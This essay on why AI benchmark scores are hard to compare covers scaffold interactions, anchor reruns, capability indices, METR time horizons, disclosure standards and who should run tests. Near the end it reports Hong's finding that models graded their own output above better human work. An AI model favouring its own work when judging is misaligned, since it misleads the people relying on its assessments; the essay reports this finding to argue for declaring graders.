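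Here is an invented example, in which models A and B take the same benchmark with an old scaffold and a new one:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 64% | +4 |
| Model B | 50% | 70% | +20 |

The overall average is 61. Model A averages 62 and model B averages 60, so the model effects are +1 and −1. The old scaffold averages 55 and the new one 67, so the condition effects are −6 and +6. With no interaction, A would score 61 + 1 − 6 = 56 with the old scaffold. It actually scores 60, so the interaction is +4. In each of the other three cells, the interaction is also either +4 or −4.

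Someone who knew only the old scores and added the average change of 12 points would predict 72% for A and 62% for B, putting the wrong model first. The ranking reverses because the interaction, at 4 points, is larger than the model effect, at 1. If both models had gained 12 points, the interaction would have been zero, and the same correction would have worked for a third model that nobody had rerun.

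We need at least two models to tell these cases apart. The 37-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which EconoTimes (2026) also reported, is the sum of the condition effect and the interaction, so we can't use it to predict what another model would gain.

Percentages also stop at 100, so a model at 95% can't gain 12 points. Statisticians often avoid this problem by using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On this scale, a change that takes one model from 50% to 60% would take another from 90% to about 93%. Converting to log-odds removes some interactions, but never one that reverses a ranking, because any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher also keeps the order of the models within each condition.

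### How large are real interactions?

With coding agents, interactions between model and scaffold can be as large as the differences between models. When Bjarnason and colleagues switched from nano-agent to R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 lost 29 points and DeepSWE-preview gained 3. Splitting their four scores in the same way gives model effects of about ±8.2 points and interactions of about ±7.9. The two nearly cancel with R2E-Gym, so Devstral-2's lead almost disappears.

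The CAIS results on SWE-Bench Pro are similar. Moving from Terminus 2 to Codex added 4 points to GPT-5.4's score and 15 to GPT-5.4 nano's. The gains still differ when converted to log-odds, at 0.17 and 0.60.

Li and colleagues estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in written-answer scores on four question-and-answer benchmarks. Interactions accounted for 41 to 54% of the variation, and on three of the benchmarks the choice of settings explained more than the choice of model. The exact shares are uncertain because the study had only three small models and one score for each combination, which makes it hard to separate interaction from noise. But if interactions are anywhere near that large, a table of offsets could not convert one harness's scores into another's.

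METR's change of software is a more encouraging case. It ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect:

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates, and the five models stayed in the same order, even though the changes go in both directions and so look like a large interaction. When METR repeated the comparison with three models on the new tasks, the differences almost vanished. GPT-4o went from 6 minutes to 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56 to 57, and o3 from 116 to 119. METR concludes that the software explains a fairly small share of the changes in its estimates, and that most came from the new tasks and chance.

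### Running old models again

The safest way to compare an old score with a new one is to run the old model under the new condition. If there are too many old models for that, testers can rerun some of them as *anchors*:

1. They choose several models that differ in strength and come from different developers.
2. They run each one under both conditions.
3. If the changes agree to within the noise, they apply the average change to the models they didn't rerun.
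4. If the changes disagree, they leave the other old scores unconverted.

A converted score is less certain than a measured one. Suppose every score has a standard error of 2 points. The change in one anchor has a standard error of 2.8 points (2 × √2), and the average change over four anchors has one of 1.4. A score converted with this average has a standard error of √(2² + 1.4²), or about 2.4 points. Any interaction would increase the error further.

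The choice of anchors matters too. When Epoch AI raised its FrontierMath token budget, it reran only strong recent models. People most want to compare those models, but their gains are a poor guide to how a weak model would have scored with more tokens.

METR estimated new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in its old data. Some of the rest were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed big changes to the scaffold before they could use its tools. Others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR tested two models, o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, just before OpenAI withdrew them, but it had to run the new tasks on the old software.

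To draw a trend back to 2019, METR therefore joined the old estimates for the three earliest models to the new estimates for later ones. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both calculations use the same earliest points, which strongly influence the slope. The horizons of the two GPT-4 models fell by between a third and more than half under the new version, and nobody knows how GPT-2's would have changed.

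Scheibler's tuning forks could still be measured after forty years in a storeroom, but a hosted model can't be tested once the company switches it off. Models with public weights are therefore better long-term anchors, though they still need software and hardware that can run them in the same way.

### Linking tests through shared models

Statistical linking can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models connect their tests. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out. The formula is

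score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores on it rise as capability rises.
- σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

In another invented example, Model M's scores link two tests that both have a slope of 1. M scores 73% on the old test, which puts it 1 unit above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the new test, which puts it 1 unit below that one's, so the new test is 2 units harder. Model N has taken only the new test and scored 50%, so its capability equals the new test's difficulty, which is 2 units above the old test's. The formula predicts that N would score σ(2), or 88%, on the old test.

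Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so one shared model isn't enough. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these connect too few benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the index has since grown to 41 benchmarks.

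The fit can't determine where zero falls on the scale or how big a unit is. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says the absolute values are meaningless by themselves.

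The method assumes that a single number describes a model's capability. In log-odds, the predicted score is α_b × (C_m − D_b). Harder tests lower every model's score and steeper ones spread models out, but the formula doesn't allow for a model that is especially good at one kind of test. Linking therefore works when interactions between models and tests are small, but it doesn't correct for them.

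They are often small enough. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues also found clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

At the top of the current index, the overall ranking also differs from the ranking on software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Someone who used the overall index to predict which model would do better on a new programming test would probably pick the wrong one.

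Several other things can go wrong:

- **Floors and ceilings.** The formula runs from 0 to 100%, but guessing earns some marks on a multiple-choice test, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%.
- **New, very hard benchmarks.** If nearly every model scores close to zero, the data say little about how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests.
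- **Mixed conditions.** Many scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, yet the fit treats them as results from the same test.
- **Double counting.** Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the questions would be the same.
- **Training for the test.** Developers can tune a model to popular benchmarks, which makes its capability look too high. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more.

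Epoch AI also refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Anyone who quotes an index value therefore needs to give the date.

### A percentage has no unit of its own

France's A 435 and Stuttgart's A 440 were rival standards, but anyone could express both in hertz and find that they were 20 cents apart. The hertz is defined in terms of the second, so 435 Hz would have meant the same thing even if every tuning fork in Paris had been lost.

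A benchmark percentage is the share of tasks a model passes on one particular list. Suppose a model passes 80 tasks out of 100, and the benchmark's owner then removes 20 easy ones that every model passes. The model now passes 60 out of 80, or 75%. Its score has dropped 5 points, but the model is no worse. There is no outside unit for comparing the two scores, so we know that 80% on the old list and 75% on the new one are the same performance only because we can see which tasks the model passed.

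Index points don't fix this, because they depend on two commercial models, much as the kilogram used to depend on one metal cylinder. Epoch AI may also choose different reference models later.

METR's time horizon is the most serious attempt at an independent unit. METR (2026) gives the formula for the chance that a model completes a task:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β is a slope. The formula closely resembles Epoch AI's, with log t in place of the benchmark's difficulty. Unlike that difficulty, t comes from timing people, so in principle it doesn't depend on how any AI model performs. Two laboratories with different tasks could therefore report their results in minutes.

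A minute is a fixed unit, but the time a task takes varies from person to person. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Where it has no timing, a researcher estimates the length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of 4. The new version has 31 tasks expected to take a person 8 hours or more, and people had been timed on only 5 of them.

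*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if the people METR timed were all systematically fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow. Similarly, Appunn's tonometer gave the wrong frequencies but the right intervals between them. The doubling time would be wrong, however, if METR had given its harder tasks to better people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

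Equal proportional increases in human task time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

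The choice of tasks also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of almost 12 hours on METR's full set and just over 7 hours without the tasks METR had made public. METR attributes most of the difference to a few optimisation tasks where the model did very well. In March 2026 METR removed a mistaken term from its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and its error margins often extend a factor of 2 in each direction.

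These problems are getting worse as models improve, because fewer tasks are hard enough to show where a strong model starts to fail. METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

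## Should AI developers share a declared test condition?

AI developers should at least publish the conditions behind every score, because otherwise nobody can reproduce or compare the scores. Some people also want every developer to test under one agreed condition, or want outsiders to run the tests. An agreed condition makes models easier to compare but can hide what a model does with better tools, so developers should report a score under that condition and another with better tools. Outside testing reduces a company's temptation to inflate its scores, but outsiders often get less access to a model than its developer has.

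### Publishing the conditions

Every Eval Ever is a community project with a common file format for benchmark results and a public database to hold them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes four blocks of information in each record:

- who produced the result, and how;
- which model they tested, and whether they used a hosted service or ran it themselves;
- the settings for generating answers, such as temperature;
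- the scores, and how to interpret them.

Contributors can also attach the model's answer to every question, so a reader can count how many results changed between two runs.

Software converts results from HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness into the format. Nobody can delete a record or quietly overwrite it, and when two results conflict, the database keeps both. It holds about 230,000 results so far. Developers disclosed the platform that served the model for only 2% of them, and settings such as temperature for less than a quarter.

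The format allows blank fields. Requiring contributors to name the platform would have excluded nearly all the results already published. But a developer reporting a new score knows the platform and has much less excuse for leaving that field blank. The project could reasonably require more fields for new results than for old ones.

Sometimes one extra fact is enough to make two results comparable. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the project found people reporting it per token, per word and per byte. The formula is

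perplexity = e^(total loss / number of units)

where the loss is the model's total prediction error, measured with natural logarithms. Suppose the loss is 3,900 on a text of 1,300 tokens, 1,000 words or 6,000 bytes. The perplexity is 20.1 per token, 49.4 per word and 1.9 per byte, for the same model and the same text. Anyone who knows the three counts can convert one figure into another exactly.

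Developers could also report standard errors with little extra work. In September Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work at the command line, while Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%. Vellum, an AI software company, gives the standard errors as 3.5 to 4.5 points. If each is 4 points, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 5.7. Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 is nearly five times that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it, but Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 is less than one standard error.

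Even complete disclosure doesn't make two developers' scores comparable if they used different scaffolds. Readers can see the problem but can't fix it without running the models again.

Declarations can also be wrong. A system card is the technical report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. The company changed the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high", and changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. These errors are small, but they affect information a reader needs to reproduce a score. A harness that writes its own settings to a file would prevent most of them.

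### What should a declaration contain?

The faults that have moved scores by several points suggest this list:

- **Model.** The exact snapshot, reasoning effort and temperature, and any safeguard that can refuse a task or pass it to another model.
- **Tasks.** The benchmark's version, any tasks left out, and the grader, with its version if it is an AI model.
- **Software.** The harness and scaffold with version numbers, the full prompts, and the tools available to the model.
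- **Limits.** Time, tokens and money per task, and both the guaranteed and the maximum memory, as Anthropic advises.
- **Hosting.** The provider, the interface, the dates of the run, and the treatment of failed requests.
- **Attempts.** The number per task, the rule for combining them, and the standard error.
- **Selection.** The other settings that the tester tried, with their scores.
- **Interests.** Who ran the test, who paid for it, and who could edit the report.

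Reporting the best of several results can raise a score without anyone cheating, though people rarely ask about it. Suppose a developer tries five equally good settings, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the five scores will on average be about 1.7 points too high (1.16 × 1.5). If the developer publishes only that score, readers cannot correct for this.

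Laboratories in other fields already follow similar rules. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a report to identify the method and any departures from it. The report must also give the test conditions and the measurement uncertainty where readers need them to interpret the result. In its voluntary AI risk management framework of 2023, NIST asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools.

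California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to name the scaffold or effort level behind a coding score. New York and Illinois have passed broadly similar laws.

### Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, with a table comparing them to rival models. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that one or the other leads on 13 of the table's 15 lines.

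FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model's change to a program is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Fable ran at "xhigh" effort and Carbon at "medium".

The obvious complaint is that this was unfair to Carbon, but more effort doesn't always help. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives the results for Fable's two highest settings:

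| Effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 |
| Max | 45.7% | $44.70 |

Medium may have been Carbon's best setting too. We'd need its other scores to know.

Anthropic's use of xhigh instead of max effort increased Fable 5.2's lead over Astra from 2.9 points to 6.3. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's default in June was maximum effort, averaged over five trials. Anthropic published both results, so a careful reader can work out the difference.

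From the list above, the published details for FrontierCode cover the benchmark's version, Fable's effort level and the cost of each task. Anthropic also warns in the system card that the companies used different tasks for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, which makes that comparison loose. Several rows of the table have no score for Carbon. Readers also need Astra's effort level, both scaffolds, the number of attempts and the standard errors to tell whether the 6.3-point gap comes from the models or the set-ups. These details belong beside the score, because few people will search a 264-page system card for them.

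The count of 13 out of 15 includes one test of office work twice, because Anthropic scored it in two ways. Fable won by one method and lost to Opus 5.5 by the other. The count also combines two products. Like their predecessors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. But Mythos achieved the leading scores in cybersecurity and protein design, and most customers can't buy it because only approved organisations can use it.

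Artificial Analysis includes some test conditions in the name it gives the model. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score for "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", which shows the effort level and that the safeguards could switch work to another model.

### Reporting the nearby scores

A complete declaration describes one set of conditions, so it can't show whether a slightly different set would have changed the result. Li and colleagues propose a reporting card, the GRID card, that tries to fill this gap. It records:

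1. the value of every setting, including a fingerprint of the model's weights;
2. the score under those settings;
3. the lowest, average and highest scores across a named group of alternative settings;
4. how often the model would pass or fail a given mark across that group;
5. how stable its ranking against other models is, if the card is for comparing them;
6. everything the testers didn't vary.

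For Qwen2.5-7B on BBQ, the test of social bias, the third entry would read 33.1%, 69.4% and 86.0%. Now suppose a buyer requires a score of 70%. Of the 48 settings, 20 fell on one side of that mark and 28 on the other. If two testers each picked a different setting at random, the chance that they would disagree about whether the model passed is

2 × 20 × 28 / (48 × 47) = 49.6%

That's about as informative as a coin toss, and a single score would have hidden it.

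The card's weakness is that somebody has to choose the alternative settings. On CrowS-Pairs, another bias test, one pair of models changed places in 3 of 12 settings, but no pair did when Li and colleagues left out the prompt that told the model to think step by step. A developer who wanted a ranking to look stable could leave that prompt out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a claimant can game the card this way, and that a version for official use would need someone other than the claimant in charge of it.

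### One scaffold, or the best one for each model?

If everyone used the same scaffold, limits and hosting rules, most of these problems would shrink. Readers could compare scores directly, and anyone could check a result by running the same code. Epoch AI thinks a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models.

A shared test condition isn't enough to find out how much the best models can do. Epoch AI says that requires testing with leading products such as Claude Code, which developers build around their own models. As with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, the right test condition depends on what the score is meant to measure.

 

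A researcher comparing two training methods wants to hold everything except the model constant. But a regulator worried that a model could break into computers wants to know the most it can do, and testing it with a plain scaffold that halves its score gives false reassurance.

Testing each model with its best set-up also has a weakness, because the search for that set-up could go on indefinitely. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks improving the score on that one test and nothing else. A company with more engineers can also search for longer, which will make its model look better.

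A common scaffold isn't neutral either, because some models have trained with it or something like it. Any choice will be a compromise, as France's choice of 435 Hz was in 1859. People copied even that single number wrongly, so developers who agree on a scaffold would need to share the exact code. A written description leaves too much room for interpretation.

Effort is the hardest setting to standardise because each company defines its own levels, and one company's "high" need not equal another's. A spending limit avoids this problem. If the limit were an average of $15 a task on FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 could run at xhigh but not at max, and other developers could spend the same amount however they liked.

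But prices change. Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, so at the older model's prices the same xhigh run would have cost $17.74 a task and exceeded the limit. Anyone who sets a limit in dollars has to include a dated price list.

Developers could mostly resolve the conflict by reporting two scores, one from the common set-up and one from their own. On SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, GPT-5.4 nano would have had a common score of 37.4%, from CAIS's run with Terminus 2, and a developer score of 52.4%, from OpenAI. Customers could see from the 15-point difference that they shouldn't expect the higher score without OpenAI's software.

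### MLPerf's two divisions

The computer industry has reported results in two columns for years. MLPerf is a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies can enter either of two divisions:

- In the *closed* division, they must use a model equivalent to the official reference model, so that differences in speed come from the hardware and the software that drives it.
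- In the *open* division, they can change the model, for example by using a smaller one that does the same job.

Companies run the tests themselves and submit their code and logs. Other entrants can examine a submission before MLCommons publishes the results. Competitors have a strong motive to find mistakes, so this review provides outside checking with few extra resources.

MLPerf's closed division fixes the model and tests the system around it. The same arrangement would carry over to language models if the benchmark fixed the system and tested the model instead. MLPerf's task is easier in one respect, because its main results are times and speeds, which mean the same thing everywhere. But the closed division still has a neutrality problem, because a reference model can favour chips designed for that kind of model, much as a common scaffold can favour models that have used it.

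A developer might also enter only the division that suits it. For AI models, the common column would be much more useful if a missing score counted against the developer, or if an outside tester could supply it.

### Who should run the tests?

The simplest form of common testing would leave the companies in charge. They could agree on methods for the public benchmarks, use them to test their current and withdrawn models, and sign one joint report. Developers that have kept the weights of withdrawn models can still run them, so this approach could supply anchor models that outsiders can no longer access. It would also be quick to start. But each company would still be grading its own models, unless the others could inspect its logs, as MLPerf entrants can inspect each other's.

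An independent body would have less reason to prefer one model's success. It could receive each model before release, run it with both the common scaffold and the developer's own, and publish the results on launch day. Similar arrangements already exist for some safety tests. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before its release and began its summary by stating the terms. Anthropic paid nothing, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers may object to Anthropic's editing rights, but the disclosure lets them take those rights into account.

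METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on one task, training a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. It tested an early snapshot, and its observations date from 23 September, 47 days before the release, so the results would not reflect anything Anthropic changed in between. METR refers readers to a later assessment, published on 5 November, for which it had much more internal information. An ordinary software developer's API access is enough to run a benchmark, but METR needed more to address its broader question of how far AI is automating research at Anthropic.

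Outside testers face practical obstacles too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safety filter kept several organisations from evaluating it fully. Anthropic points out that a developer can reserve hardware for its tests, while outsiders can't easily do that. Testers may also hesitate to send secret questions to a developer's own service, which Epoch AI notes often gives weaker guarantees of data security than other providers do. If the model is closed, they may have no other service to use.

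A single testing body would also apply its own mistakes to every model. Its results would look consistent, and nobody would have a second set to check them against. BIPM's rule for the kilogram requires independent methods to agree, which suggests having at least two testing bodies with separately written harnesses.

Governments have tried joint testing on a small scale. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes announced the results of a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. One lesson was that small differences in method can affect the results. Unlike private testers, national institutes don't depend on AI companies for income, but they depend on governments, which may want their own country's models to do well.

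Researchers can also check developers' reports without running any models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a research centre in Norway, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google on how transparent and verifiable they were. Such a comparison can't reveal a wrong score, but it costs little and needs no company's permission.

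### Tuning, ageing and cost

Developers would certainly tune their models to a standard test, as they already do with popular benchmarks. The remedy is to publish the test method but keep the questions secret. Knowing the scaffold and time limit in advance does little harm if the tasks are new. Writing new tasks and keeping them secret is expensive, however, and a benchmark's funder may want to see them. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and had access to part of it.

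A standard would also go out of date. A time limit that was generous for one generation of models can be too short for the next, which works on harder tasks for longer. Crash testing has the same problem. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has tightened its tests repeatedly since 1997, and it dates its ratings because five stars in one year don't mean the same as five stars in another. AI benchmarks could use version numbers in the same way, as many already do, and run some models on both the old and new versions at each change.

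Cost is a more serious objection, especially for small developers and universities. Every Eval Ever estimates that reproducing the combined results in its database could cost up to $370,000. The estimate excludes agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost the most. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort generated 275 million tokens for Artificial Analysis's index. At $40 per million, that comes to $11,000 for the output alone.

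The proposals would add very different amounts to this bill. Publishing the conditions costs almost nothing, since the harness already has most of them. A second run with a common scaffold might double the cost. The full GRID card is too expensive for a model like Fable 5.2, because 48 settings at $11,000 each would cost $528,000. A tester could save money by using fewer tasks, but halving the number increases the sampling error by about 41%. For expensive models, probably no one will pay for more than three or four well-chosen alternative settings.

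Shared results would also save money. If people trusted a published score and knew its conditions, fewer of them would need to repeat the test.

### Could everyone agree on the wrong test?

A shared test condition makes scores comparable but doesn't make them relevant to real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on the real tasks, which people graded, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees and Astra averaged 65%. Neither met the standard on any task.

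Changing the index's test conditions would not necessarily have revealed that 17-point gap, because the index and the work tasks measure different quantities. Someone choosing a model for research needs the work-task results. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a reason to declare the grader, since a model with the same bias could have given quite different marks.

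Tests on real work don't agree on the best model either. In the same month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, though they rated it poor at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, while Epoch AI chose the work it does itself. Both choices are reasonable, but they favour different models.

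Developers can therefore agree on how to report a test without agreeing on which test matters most. A standard that named one official set of tasks would be riskier, because companies would optimize their models for it and buyers might stop looking at anything else. Kan and colleagues deliberately left government and real estate out of GDPx, for example, so a housing department that bought the top-scoring model would still have to try it on its own work.
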